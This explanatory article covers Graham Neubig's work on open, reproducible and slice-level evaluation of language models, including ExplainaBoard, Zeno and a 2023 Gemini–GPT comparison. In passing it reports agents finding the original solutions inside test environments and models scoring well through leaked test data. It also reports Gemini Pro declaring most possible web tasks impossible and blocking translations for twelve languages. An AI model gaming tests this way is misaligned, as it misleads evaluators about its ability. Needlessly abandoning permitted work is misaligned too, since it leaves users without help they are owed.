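# Graham Neubig's work on open and reproducible evaluation of language models

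## Why does Neubig think a single leaderboard score is not enough?

People who build or buy language models compare them mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by those scores. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since at least 2021, usually with co-authors, that such a ranking leaves out most of what a reader needs to trust it or act on it.

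Schmidt Sciences' profile page, *Graham Neubig*, lists him as an associate professor at the Language Technologies Institute and chief scientist of All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands coding agents. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.) The relevant work begins with *EXPLAINABOARD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2021), which has Neubig as last author and presents ExplainaBoard, a leaderboard with built-in analysis. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, which compares Google's and OpenAI's models, appeared on 18 December 2023 and was revised six days later. BehaviorBox, a method for finding where two models differ, followed in June 2025. On 29 January 2026, OpenHands (2026) launched the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard for models that do software work.

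### How two careful teams get different scores

A benchmark might have four multiple-choice questions, one of which asks which planet has the most known moons and offers (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Saturn and (D) Venus. The tester puts the question into a prompt, the exact text the model receives, perhaps after an instruction and a few solved examples. The model replies, "Saturn has the most, so (C)." A program then finds the answer in that sentence, which is called answer extraction. A metric compares the extracted answer with the key and gives 1 or 0, and the tester averages the results over the four questions. The code that does all this is called the evaluation harness.

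Suppose the model answered the other three items with a bare letter and got two of them right, and two teams score the same four outputs. One team's harness reads the first character of each output. On the planet question that character is an S, which is not an option, so the item scores 0 and the model gets 50%. The other team's harness looks for the last capital letter standing alone, finds the C, and reports 75%.

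In practice, scores from different harnesses have differed by about 15 points. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers using different harnesses reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

Changing only the prompt format can lower a model's score to about what guessing would yield. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) tested the older open model GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, with two common prompt styles. The "cloze" prompt doesn't show the answer options together, and the test software checks which answer text the model rates as the most probable continuation. The MMLU-style prompt lists lettered options, and the model has to pick a letter. Accuracy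 was 72.4% with the cloze prompt and 26.5%, about chance level, with the lettered one. After reading the outputs, the team concluded that the model had failed to follow the lettered format, so a tester who used only that format would have underestimated how well the model could answer the questions.

A benchmark score also depends on how results are averaged. One can average over all MMLU questions, or first within each subject and then across subjects, and Biderman and colleagues report that the choice moves results by several percentage points. Scores can still differ when evaluators follow the same procedure. When Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used harness, one benchmark contained different test examples in the official run and the rerun because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, one model's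 official outputs were blank and had scored zero.

### From three complaints to three demands

In the ExplainaBoard paper, Liu and colleagues credit leaderboards with a standard setup that makes it easier to compare models across organisations. But they worry that the prestige of a top place can lead researchers to chase a higher score and neglect understanding their systems. Their first complaint, "interpretability", is that a single number ranks systems but doesn't show what each is good and bad at. The second, "interactivity", is that the tables are static, so a reader can't explore where model A beats model B. The third, "reliability", is that most leaderboards don't indicate how firm a ranking is, especially on small datasets.

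Scores on small datasets are imprecise. If a model gets a fraction p of n items right, the 95% confidence interval, which reflects the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample, is roughly p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, has 164 items, so at p = 0.5 the interval is about 7.7 points either way. Comparing two models item by item on the same test can reduce this uncertainty. Biderman and colleagues note that practitioners often tout small gains on datasets of this kind.

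Taken together with what Neubig and his co-authors wrote later, the complaints grow into three demands: evaluation should be reproducible, fine-grained and openly comparable.

An evaluation is reproducible when every model is run with the same prompts and code, and both are public. The 2021 paper puts little emphasis on this, probably because leaderboards at the time already had a fixed setup. By late 2023, the scores people quoted often came from developers' own reports. Google published results for Gemini that rivalled those of OpenAI's GPT models, but Neubig and his colleagues complained in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* that Google had released neither the exact evaluation details nor the model's predictions. So they ran the models themselves with the same prompts and published the code.

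Giving every model the same prompt is less neutral than it sounds, though. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, Biderman and colleagues found that switching from the cloze prompt to the lettered one raised Mistral-7B from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B from 40.2% to 25.9%, so using either prompt for both models favors one of them. Those are small models from 2023, and stronger ones presumably cope better with different formats, but a similar problem arises with agents. In results that Batzner and colleagues collected, replacing one scaffold (the software that wraps a model and gives it tools) with another substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus and lowered that of another. Testers who use identical conditions are therefore still choosing which conditions to use, and the main advantage is that outsiders can see that choice and try a different one.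 Running several prompts and reporting the spread of scores is better where the budget allows.

Fine-grained evaluation breaks results down by slice, a subset of test items that share a property such as length or language. This is the oldest strand of the argument, and Neubig has kept returning to it. In 2021 the question was where model A outperforms model B, and Neubig opened with nearly the same question when announcing *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) on Bluesky on 9 June 2025. The paper compared models on about 80 million words of web text, books, code and academic papers, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The chat-tuned version of Llama 2 7B did clearly worse overall than the untuned one, 13.9 against 9.9. Yet when the method grouped words by context, it found features of dialogue and conversation on which chat-tuned models did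 better. Anyone who saw only the overall figures would conclude that tuning had made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text.

BehaviorBox also argues that slices a tester defines in advance, by length for instance, help only if the tester already knows which properties matter. Its method searches for the groups instead. The paper's evidence is less firm than a score, however, because the authors relied largely on inspecting the groups by eye. Another language model wrote the labels, and the authors corrected or discarded bad ones.

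Splitting results into slices also makes them less reliable. By the formula above, a slice of 40 items has an interval of about 15 points either way at p = 0.5, and someone who looks at enough slices will find a striking result by luck. Liu and colleagues recognized at least the first problem and put error bars on every slice.

Finally, "openly comparable" means that testers publish the system outputs, what the model produced for each item, so that others can run analyses nobody had planned. ExplainaBoard covered about 400 systems at publication, and the team had to implement 265 of them itself because researchers did not normally release outputs, which the team regrets in a footnote. For agents, the equivalent is the trace, the full record of an agent's steps on one task. In *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, Neubig (2026) promises full traces with every evaluation and calls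 them important for understanding models "beyond just pass/fail metrics".

That post is one of the few places where Neubig speaks alone. The three complaints of 2021 come from a group of ten authors led by Pengfei Liu. The complaint about Google is closer to his own words, since the paper's appendix credits him with the introduction, the setup and the conclusions. Under his own name, he recommends narrower and more practical steps: publishing the traces, testing more than one kind of task, and considering cost and speed as well as accuracy. Neither the February 2026 post nor his interview about the index, TFiR's *Which LLM Wins at Real Coding*, mentions confidence intervals, which were prominent in 2021. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. OpenHands works with any company's model, so it gains more from good comparisons between models than from any one model winning.

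### Others who want the same thing, or nearly

Biderman and colleagues maintain lm-eval, one of the most popular harnesses. Their advice, which overlaps heavily with Neubig's, is to release the exact evaluation code, print the prompts, report uncertainty, and read the outputs before believing the score. They are blunter than he is about motives, saying that evaluations double as advertisements and that the field has accepted a norm in which "model developers grade their own homework". Independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible, have to pay for access to the models they test.

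The lm-eval team differs from Neubig on how to reach a common standard. When conventions for a benchmark conflict, lm-eval gives priority to what the people who train models have agreed on, partly because those people are hard to persuade and partly because outsiders often cannot rerun their models. Neubig's team, in its Gemini study, instead used the same prompts for every model and accepted results that disagreed with the developers' numbers. This is a better check on whether published scores hold up, although lm-eval's approach produces scores more consistent with them. The lm-eval team also pays little attention to slices and recommends analyzing errors by hand.

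*Every Eval Ever* instead starts with results that already exist. Batzner and colleagues designed a standard record for an evaluation result, with fields for who ran the test (the developer or somebody else), how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the metric means. The accompanying database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results converted from 31 formats. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both and shows how the methods differed.

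The most useful part of *Every Eval Ever* may be its measurement of what people leave out. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, and 27% name the platform that served the model. That is decent evidence that the complaint about Google describes a general habit. The paper's standard is less strict than what Neubig demands. It accepts incomplete records and makes per-item outputs optional, because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing records. As a result, when details are missing, the database can show that two runs disagree but not why. The agreement between the two camps is also not wholly independent, since four of the paper's authors wrote a 2026 paper on agents with Neubig.

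Cost is another reason to publish model outputs, though Neubig doesn't stress it in his own texts. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of rerunning the results in the database at up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs. Few university groups can pay that, but almost anyone can download published outputs.

### One number, and leaked answers

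An average score depends on weights that the reader didn't choose. An average over five kinds of software task suits a developer who divides the week among them in the same proportions. *The OpenHands Index*, by Michelini and Neubig, reported about three months after the index launched that Claude was far ahead in software testing while GPT led in information gathering, so a team that mainly does one of these should not choose by the average. Neubig partly accepts that a single ranking helps people settle on a model. In the TFiR interview, he says OpenHands built the index because users ask whether each new release is any good and want to know quickly. He calls it "just meant to be a first pass", with the real test coming in deployment. A single score is therefore still useful for cutting thirty candidates to three.

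*Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021) proposes improving the single leaderboard score by estimating each system's skill together with the difficulty of each test item. This gives a sounder ranking and can expose items with wrong labels. But the calculation requires a record of which items each system got right, so published per-item results are useful even to people who defend a single score.

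Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is the more awkward objection because openness may make it worse. Reiter (2025), in *do a sanity check on your experiments*, lists it among the common ways models "cheat", which means solving test problems without showing how they would do in real use. IBM Research points out that AI tests reuse a fixed set of questions year after year, which raises the odds that a model has been trained on them. Every published prompt, output and trace puts another copy of the test on the web, sometimes with a correct solution. Running the same prompts on every model doesn't solve this, because some models may have had more prior exposure to the test than others. The Gemini paper includes a caveat about leaked data.

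One reply is that many of these benchmarks were public long before Neubig's teams ran them, so withholding the outputs would protect little. A hidden test also requires everyone to trust whoever holds it. A reasonable compromise would be to write new items, keep them private while they are in use, publish the code from the start, and release the items and outputs once the items are retired. Buyers have a simpler option, which is to test models on tasks like their own. Microsoft (2026) gives developers this advice, noting that a leaderboard alone cannot distinguish a generally better model from one tuned to the benchmark. OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained* describes how to run an evaluation on a team's own work.

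Neubig's February 2026 post is about a related problem, in which agents found the original solutions inside the test environment. Traces could reveal this because an agent had to run a command to reach the answer. A model that remembers the answer from training runs no such command, so its trace may look as if it solved the task itself.

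## How do ExplainaBoard and Zeno show where a model fails?

Both tools score a model slice by slice, as Neubig had done for machine translation before either tool existed. *compare-mt* (Neubig, Dou and colleagues, 2019) presents a free program that checks the outputs of two translation systems against a human translation and reports where the systems differ. Translation researchers often rank systems by BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with the human one. The team argued that researchers can't tell from a one-point gain in BLEU what changed in the translations.

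Their example compares two Slovak-to-English systems. One is an older, phrase-based system, which pieces a translation together from phrase pairs found in existing translations, and the other is a newer neural network. The network scored higher overall, with 24.03 BLEU against 22.43, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But the phrase-based system did better on very long sentences and on rare words. For example, it correctly produced "Beth Israel's in Boston", where the network wrote "Beat Isaill is in Boston". For a text full of long sentences and unusual names, the phrase-based system might have been the better choice despite its lower score.

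compare-mt could also look for differences that nobody had predicted. It counts how often each system correctly produces a given word or phrase, m₁ times for the first system and m₂ for the second, and calculates (m₁ + α) / (m₁ + m₂ + 2α). Values near 1 favor the first system and values near 0 the second. The constant α keeps phrases that occur only once or twice from dominating the list. The phrase-based system never got "hemisphere" right and the network did so five times, which with α = 1 gives 1/7, or 0.14. The team traced this to a misspelling, "hemispher", that the phrase-based system had picked up when its training process matched words wrongly. Slicing by sentence length would hardly have revealed that.

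A year later, Fu, Liu and Neubig (2020) turned the slicing into a general procedure in *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*. Named entity recognition is the task of finding names in a text and labelling them as people, places, organizations and so on. They studied twelve models and six datasets, and sliced the results by eight attributes, which are properties a program can calculate for each test item. Some are simple, such as the number of words in a name, while others depend on the training data. One of these is "label consistency", the share of a name's appearances in the training data that carry the same label as in the test. If "New York" appears ten times in the training data, eight of them labelled as a place, and is also labelled as a place in the test, its label consistency is 0.8.

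Even the most advanced models in the study did badly on names with low label consistency. Fu and colleagues reasoned that a model needs more of the surrounding text when a name's past labels are misleading, so they supplied it. On some datasets, this raised F1 scores, which combine precision (how many of the names a model reports are right) with recall (how many of the real names it finds). The largest gain was 10 points, and the extra context could have helped for other reasons. Still, this is some of the better evidence that slicing is useful, because the diagnosis led to a change that improved the results.

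### ExplainaBoard, step by step

ExplainaBoard applies the same procedure to many tasks. Its developers first define the attributes for a task. The program then sorts the test items into slices (called "buckets" in ExplainaBoard) by the value of an attribute. The slices either cover equal ranges of values or contain equal numbers of items. The program calculates a score and a 95% confidence interval for each slice.

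Liu and colleagues compute the intervals with a method called the bootstrap. The program draws items at random from a slice to make a new set of the same size, in which some items are repeated and others are left out. It scores that set, repeats the process many times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. The method also works for F1, where the simple formula for percentages doesn't apply.

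An invented example shows what the intervals add. Two systems label the same 1,000 names, 900 short and 100 long. The example uses simple percentages, so the usual formula gives the intervals in brackets.

| Slice | Items | System A correct | System B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short names | 900 | 95% (93.6 to 96.4) | 93% (91.3 to 94.7) |
| Long names | 100 | 55% (45.2 to 64.8) | 73% (64.3 to 81.7) |
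| All names | 1,000 | 91% (89.2 to 92.8) | 91% (89.2 to 92.8) |

An ordinary leaderboard would show the two systems tied, but B is 18 points ahead on long names. Two intervals can overlap slightly, as these do, even when the difference between the systems is statistically clear. If each system had labelled a separate sample of 100 long names, the interval for the difference would run from about 5 to 31 points, which excludes zero.

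Both systems labelled the same names, so the exact interval depends on how many names only one system got right. For the long names, that number is between 18 and 72. If it is 18, B's lead is between about 10 and 26 points; if it is 72, the lead is between about 2 and 34. So B is better at long names of this kind, but nobody can say more precisely how much better without the answers to individual items. A's two-point lead on short names is less certain, since it could be real or luck depending on the same count for those names.

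The example doesn't establish that length is the cause. Long names might mostly be organizations, and A might be bad at organizations. Fu and colleagues similarly found that names made of common words were not reliably easier for the models, because label consistency also mattered. A buyer can still safely reweight the slices to match their own documents. If half the names in those documents are long, A would get about 75% right and B about 83%.

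ExplainaBoard's website offered seven functions built around this procedure. Single-system analysis charts one system's score by slice, and pairwise analysis charts the gap between two systems. Data bias analysis compares datasets, for instance by the average length of the names they contain. Error analysis lets a user click on a bar in the chart to read the mistakes behind it, or list the items that every chosen system got wrong, which are often either hard or mislabelled. System combination merges the answers of several systems, usually by a vote, to see whether their strengths complement each other. Confidence analysis supplies the confidence intervals. Calibration analysis checks whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy, for example whether answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues offered calibration only for classification tasks,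 because it is hard to define for more complicated outputs.

Liu and colleagues tried ExplainaBoard on CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news articles with labelled names, using their three best systems, LUKE, FLERT and FLAIR. LUKE was the best overall but did worse on longer names, and it trailed second-ranked FLERT on the names of people. Someone extracting people's names from news stories therefore had good reason to consider FLERT, though Liu and colleagues don't give the size of the gap in the text. A vote among the three systems reached 94.65 F1, a record at the time. That score is probably slightly inflated, because the team chose the systems by rank and then scored the vote on the same test set. Still, voting can only help if the systems make different mistakes, which a ranking doesn't show.

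At publication, ExplainaBoard covered 12 tasks, 50 datasets and 40 languages. Coverage was uneven, since it had 74 systems for named entity recognition and three for recognizing what a user intends. The team also had to build about two-thirds of the systems itself, which weakened the results somewhat. When a team rebuilds another group's system, the slices describe the rebuilt version, which may fail in different places from the original.

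### Zeno lets users draw the slices

Zeno began with other researchers at Carnegie Mellon. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported the project, says that Ángel Alexander Cabrera led it and that the idea dates from the fourth year of his doctorate. Before designing the tool, Cabrera and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build machine-learning systems, from data scientists to heads of small companies (*Zeno*, 2023). All 18 worked on raising overall scores, but they also checked their models on real uses because a good score had not reliably meant a good product. Ten had made test sets for particular behaviors, such as coping with common typing errors. None of those ten used a standard framework, mainly because the existing ones didn't fit their data or models. Fourteen said they had difficulty communicating a model's performance to managers and others.

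One interviewee had switched speech-to-text providers from Google to Amazon after an update to Google's service stopped it from transcribing filler words such as "um", which the team's product needed. The update may well have improved the service's average score, because many transcripts leave such words out. The researchers found their interviewees through social media, contacts at companies and referrals, so the counts describe these 18 people and not the industry.

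To use Zeno, a developer writes one Python function that runs the model and another that calculates the score. Optional functions can add a property to every item, such as the loudness of a recording, or make altered copies, such as the same recording with added noise. Users then examine the results in a web interface that requires no programming. They can select a range on a chart, see the score for the items in that range, read or listen to some of them, and save the selection as a named slice. Zeno can then track the slice's score across versions of the model and flag a decline. Users can also set a minimum score, such as 65% accuracy on quiet recordings, and export the results as a report.

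The researchers then watched four practitioners use Zeno on models they had developed or were auditing. One used it on a breast cancer detector with about 80% accuracy on 6,635 images. The dataset came with almost no information about each image, so the participant used a medical imaging library to calculate dozens of properties, filtered by them, and found that the model did much worse on denser tissue. The participant also found that many images were patches of background with no breast in them, which affected the overall score.

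In another case, a model that detects which direction a person is speaking in worked well when the speaker was up to three meters from the microphone but badly at five. The participant already knew this but could confirm it much faster with the tool. A participant without a technical background looked through two million images made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and found that every image whose prompt contained "scientist" showed a man. The fourth participant spotted new errors in a classifier of phone screenshots within seconds of opening the tool.

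The sessions lasted an hour, and the researchers had helped set everything up. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test longer use. They also had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from Zeno and how much from spending an hour looking closely at a model's mistakes. Still, the participant with the cancer detector had previously relied on overall scores alone and had not found these failures with scripts.

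### What Neubig added to Zeno

Neubig is not one of that paper's seven authors. In a 2023 interview with Slator, which covers the language industry, he began to say that he was building Zeno, then corrected himself to "helping build". He said his work with Zeno builds on a platform that calculates evaluation scores, made by Inspired Cognition, a start-up he founded in 2021. Zeno is the part that users see. Inspired Cognition had also helped develop ExplainaBoard, according to the notes that accompany Liu and colleagues' code.

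His contribution is easiest to see in Zeno Build, a companion library for running language models under many settings and loading the results into Zeno. The library's requested citation is a 2023 report by Neubig and Zhiwei He that compared OpenAI's GPT models with Microsoft Translator and other specialized translation systems. Neubig described the findings to Slator slice by slice, saying that GPT-4 was very competitive when translating into English. When translating from English, it was often a bit worse, though it kept up for French and German, and it was "dismal" for languages with little training data. It handled pronouns and other things that depend on context relatively well.

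On very long sentences, the GPT models tended to leave out small pieces of content. Neubig considers this dangerous because the result still reads naturally, so a human editor might not notice. A rarer fault appeared in Japanese, where roughly one output in a thousand also included a version in Latin letters. He guesses that the model learned this from language textbooks. A fault that rare barely changes an average score, but a company that publishes translations unchecked would want to know about it. It is also easy to fix, for instance by telling the model to output only the translation. These findings are about models from 2023, and newer ones may not have these faults.

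The translation report could have been an ExplainaBoard analysis, since sentence length and language are standard attributes there. The tools differ more in who chooses the attributes used to slice the data. ExplainaBoard's developers fix them for each task, and adding another means writing code. At publication, named entity recognition had nine attributes and sentiment classification only two. Every system gets the same slices, so two readers who look up "long names" see the same thing. Zeno's users define their own slices, which suits a company worried about quiet microphones or "um". But two users may define "quiet" differently, and their results are comparable only if they share the definition. Neubig's demand for identical conditions applies to slices as much as to prompts, and ExplainaBoard meets it more easily. Zeno seems the better design for finding out why a particular product fails.

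### Unnoticed failures and lucky slices

Both tools can leave errors unexplained when nobody has calculated the relevant feature, a limitation that BehaviorBox later tried to remove. Without a calculation of tissue density, the cancer detector would still have scored 80%, and its errors would have remained unexplained. The Zeno team responded partly by automating the search. In October 2023, Cabrera presented Zeno to potential bidders for a US intelligence research program. His presentation, *Generative AI Evaluation Platform* (Cabrera, 2023), listed a feature that automatically finds slices with many errors.

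Automatic searching makes it more likely that some slices will look bad by luck. Suppose two systems are equally good at everything, and a user compares them on 36 slices, say nine attributes with four slices each. At the usual 95% level, about two of the 36 comparisons will show a "significant" difference. If the slices were independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be 84%, but slices usually overlap, so the true figure is somewhat different. ExplainaBoard computes error bars for each slice separately and doesn't adjust them for the number of slices the user has looked at.

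The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which for 36 slices gives about 0.14%. In the invented example, B's lead on long names would arise by luck about 0.7% of the time if the systems had labelled separate samples. That is convincing if long names were the question from the start, but not if they were picked as the most striking of 36 slices. A user can also search for slices in one half of the test items and check them in the other half, although using fewer items makes the intervals wider. Outside knowledge helps too. The participant with the cancer detector tried dozens of properties, so the finding could easily have been chance, but human radiologists also find dense tissue harder to read, which makes the result easier to believe.

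Slices also get small quickly. A Zeno demonstration described by the Mozilla Foundation compares speech recognition systems on 2,140 recordings from 177 countries, or about twelve speakers per country, which is too few to conclude much about most countries. It groups speakers by continent instead, which makes the comparisons more reliable but combines very different accents.

### Are the tools still maintained?

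ExplainaBoard appears to be dormant. A March 2025 record of Liu and colleagues' repository shows the last code change on 10 March 2023 and 62 reported issues still open. Work on Zeno Build started about five weeks after that change, so Neubig's effort probably moved from one tool to the other. As of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, listed the last change to Zeno Build as 16 January 2024.

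The Zeno team archived the original repository on 5 October 2023 and directed users to its successor, ZenoHub, a hosted service with shareable online reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *Zeno* page describes the platform as maintained by the university's researchers, but the page is undated, so it is weak evidence of recent work. ZenoHub's code is public, but anyone running a private copy has to email the Zeno team for some of the settings. ZenoHub's online reports, including those Neubig's team made for its Gemini comparison, therefore depend on a small academic group continuing to run a server.

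The underlying data is easier to preserve. A slice analysis needs only a table with one row per test item, containing the input, the model's output, the score and any properties of interest, and an analyst can do most of the work in a spreadsheet. ExplainaBoard's team released its collected outputs for download, so researchers with a copy can still slice them without the website.

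## What did the 2023 comparison of Gemini and GPT models find?

In December 2023, Neubig and eight co-authors tested Google's Gemini Pro against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini Pro did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two OpenAI models, on nearly everything. The numbers below come from the revised paper, which also covers Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. All four models are long out of date. Google is now on Gemini 4, which it extended in November with *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents OpenAI's current models. The paper is still worth reading as an example of applying all three of Neubig's demands to the same set of models.

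The ten datasets cover knowledge questions, reasoning puzzles, school mathematics, programming, translation from English, and tasks on websites. The team sent the same prompts to every model through LiteLLM, software from the start-up BerriAI that converts requests from one format into the format each provider expects. This made it less likely that a quirk in the testing code would favor one company. The team also published a Zeno report for each task.

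According to the paper's statement of contributions, Neubig proposed the project, helped with the analysis, and wrote the opening and closing parts. Other team members ran the experiments. Cabrera, who led Zeno, was also a co-author.

### Which gaps are larger than chance?

GPT-4 Turbo was well ahead on most tests, and Mixtral usually trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team treated as models of the same class, had the closest scores. The paper's main table has no confidence intervals, so it doesn't show which gaps might be due to chance, but readers can make a rough estimate from the sizes of the test sets.

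If two models answer separate samples of n questions and get fractions p and q right, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their scores is 1.96 √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n) (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). This margin is too wide when both models answer the same questions, as they did here. Models tend to miss the same questions, so a sample with unusually many hard ones lowers both scores, and the effect partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

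How much it cancels depends on how closely the two models' results agree on each question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the margin on the gap is about the same as the ordinary margin on one model's score. The last column of the table below applies this rule to Gemini Pro's score.

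| Benchmark | Items | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gap | Margin, separate samples | Margin, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 65.22 | 67.75 | 2.53 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 76.42 | 78.01 | 1.59 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 59.76 | 74.39 | 14.63 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| WebArena | 812 | 7.12 | 8.87 | 1.75 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

On MMLU, where each prompt included five solved examples, the gap is small but clearly larger than sampling error. HumanEval, which tests models on writing short Python programs, has few problems, but GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 122 and Gemini Pro solved 98, a gap too large to be due to chance by either formula.

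GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, with 1,319 in the test set according to *Beyond Examples* (2024). The gap here is only 21 problems, 1,029 against 1,008, which is within the margin of error on either estimate. Whether it is significant depends on how many problems only one model solved. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of those problems, and a lead of 21 would be significant only if there were fewer than about 115 of them. Wang's rule gives an estimate of about 240, which would be too many. The team published every output, so anyone can count the actual number.

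The WebArena result is harder to judge. The gap is almost exactly equal to the margin in the last column, but that margin is calculated as if the 812 tasks were unrelated. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote the tasks for *WebArena*, which also has Neubig as last author, from 241 templates, a little over three tasks per template. In one template, the agent must create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and the tasks differ only in which two sites they name. An agent that fails one of these tasks may well fail the others for the same reason, so the benchmark provides less independent evidence than 812 unrelated tasks would.

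Miller recommends correcting for such groups of related questions. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the correction roughly tripled the standard error. In the worst case for WebArena, all tasks from the same template would succeed or fail together, and the margin would be about 1.8 times as wide, or a little over three points. The actual margin is probably between the uncorrected and worst-case values, because Zhou and colleagues found that models often completed only one version of a task. The WebArena gap could therefore easily be due to chance.

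Gemini Pro trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo on all ten datasets if its failures to return a translation count against it. Two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 trials if the datasets were independent. They aren't, since four of the ten consist of school mathematics problems, but the consistent direction is still better evidence than the doubtful gap on GSM8K or WebArena alone. "Slightly worse overall" is a fair reading of the numbers, although they don't support a confident claim about every task.

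### What the slices added

The team counted how often each model chose each of the four options on MMLU and found that Gemini Pro chose the last one, D, far too often. With about 14,000 questions, chance would move a 25% share by only about 0.7 points, so the model had a real bias toward D.

Gemini Pro's habit of choosing D may not explain its lower score. A model that picks D whenever it can't work out the answer will be right about a quarter of the time, the same as if it guessed at random. The bias lowers the score only when the model picks D instead of a correct answer it would otherwise have chosen. One could test this by shuffling the options and asking again. If Gemini Pro can identify the right answer, it should still choose it when that answer's letter changes. The finding is useful either way to developers who want a model to choose from a list, because they would know to shuffle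 the options.

On the mathematics problems, Gemini Pro had particular trouble when the correct answer was a number with many digits, but it compared relatively well with GPT-3.5 Turbo when a problem needed a long chain of reasoning. This suggests that its trouble with large answers is more likely to come from the arithmetic itself than from any extra steps those problems might require.

Both mathematics findings come from small subsets of the data, though, and the team looked at many subsets, so the bias towards D is better supported.

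### Giving up on the web

The most revealing breakdown is of the results on WebArena, where an agent has to complete tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a site for software projects and a store's management pages. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. One asks for the shop's telephone number, which appears nowhere on the site, and the agent is marked correct only if it reports that the task can't be done. Zhou and colleagues' success rates for these tasks imply that there are 36 of them, or 4.4% of the total.

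The standard instructions include a hint telling the agent to stop if it believes a task is impossible. With that hint in the prompt, Gemini Pro marked 80.6% of the tasks as impossible, or about 654 tasks, at least 618 of which were possible.

This changes how its score should be read, because an agent that declared every task impossible without opening a page would score 4.4%. Gemini Pro scored 7.12%, or about 58 tasks. If it gave up on the impossible tasks at the same rate as on the rest, about 29 of those 58 successes came from giving up. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 8.87% may also include successes of this kind. It would be fairer to report the possible and impossible tasks separately, as Zhou and colleagues did in their own paper.

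In their experiments, removing the hint lowered GPT-3.5's score from 8.75% to 6.16%, mainly because it then recognized very few of the impossible tasks. It raised GPT-4's score from 11.70% to 14.41%, because with the hint GPT-4 had abandoned more than half of the tasks that were possible. Both changes are larger than the 1.75-point gap between Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the WebArena ranking may depend on whether the prompt includes this one-sentence hint.

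A developer who saw in the breakdown how often Gemini Pro gave up would first try changing the instructions. The 7.12% score alone might lead them to conclude that the model was hopeless at using websites.

### Two averages for translation

Translation best shows why the breakdown matters, because two reasonable ways of averaging the scores lead to opposite conclusions. The models translated from English into 20 languages after seeing five examples. The score is chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

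Over all 20 languages, Gemini Pro averaged 21.68 and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 40.00, but for twelve of the languages, Gemini Pro's service mostly blocked the response and returned no translation. Over the other eight, Gemini Pro was slightly ahead, averaging 53.31 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 52.43.

The averages for the twelve blocked languages follow from these figures:

| | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
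| Sum over all 20 languages | 20 × 21.68 = 433.6 | 20 × 40.00 = 800.0 |
| Sum over the eight | 8 × 53.31 = 426.5 | 8 × 52.43 = 419.4 |
| Remainder for the twelve | 7.1 | 380.6 |
| Average over the twelve | 0.6 | 31.7 |

Gemini Pro averaged 0.6 on the twelve languages, which means it produced practically nothing usable there. It was slightly ahead of its rivals on the other eight, so its whole deficit comes from those twelve. Its overall average of 21.68 combines the two groups and therefore doesn't reflect the translation quality a user would be likely to get in any one language.

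Which average to use depends on the purpose. A company that needs all 20 languages should count a blocked response as a failure, because its customers would get no translation, but one that needs only some of the eight can ignore the blocking. Neither average is quite right for a researcher who wants to know how well Gemini Pro could translate, because the overall average counts a refusal as a terrible translation and the average over eight languages leaves out the cases that Gemini Pro blocked.

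Those cases were probably the harder ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average fell from 52.4 on the eight languages to 31.7 on the twelve, and Slator, reporting on the first version of the paper, said Gemini tended to block responses when it was less confident. Comparing the models on only the eight languages is fair for those languages, but it doesn't show how well Gemini would have done on the others.

In the conclusion, one of the parts credited to Neubig, the team writes that Gemini Pro outperforms GPT-4 Turbo on the languages it supports. This is true only by number of languages. Gemini Pro scored higher in five of the eight, but GPT-4 Turbo's average over all eight was 54.00, which is 0.69 higher than Gemini Pro's. GPT-4 Turbo's leads in the other three languages must therefore add up to about 5.5 points more than Gemini Pro's five leads combined.

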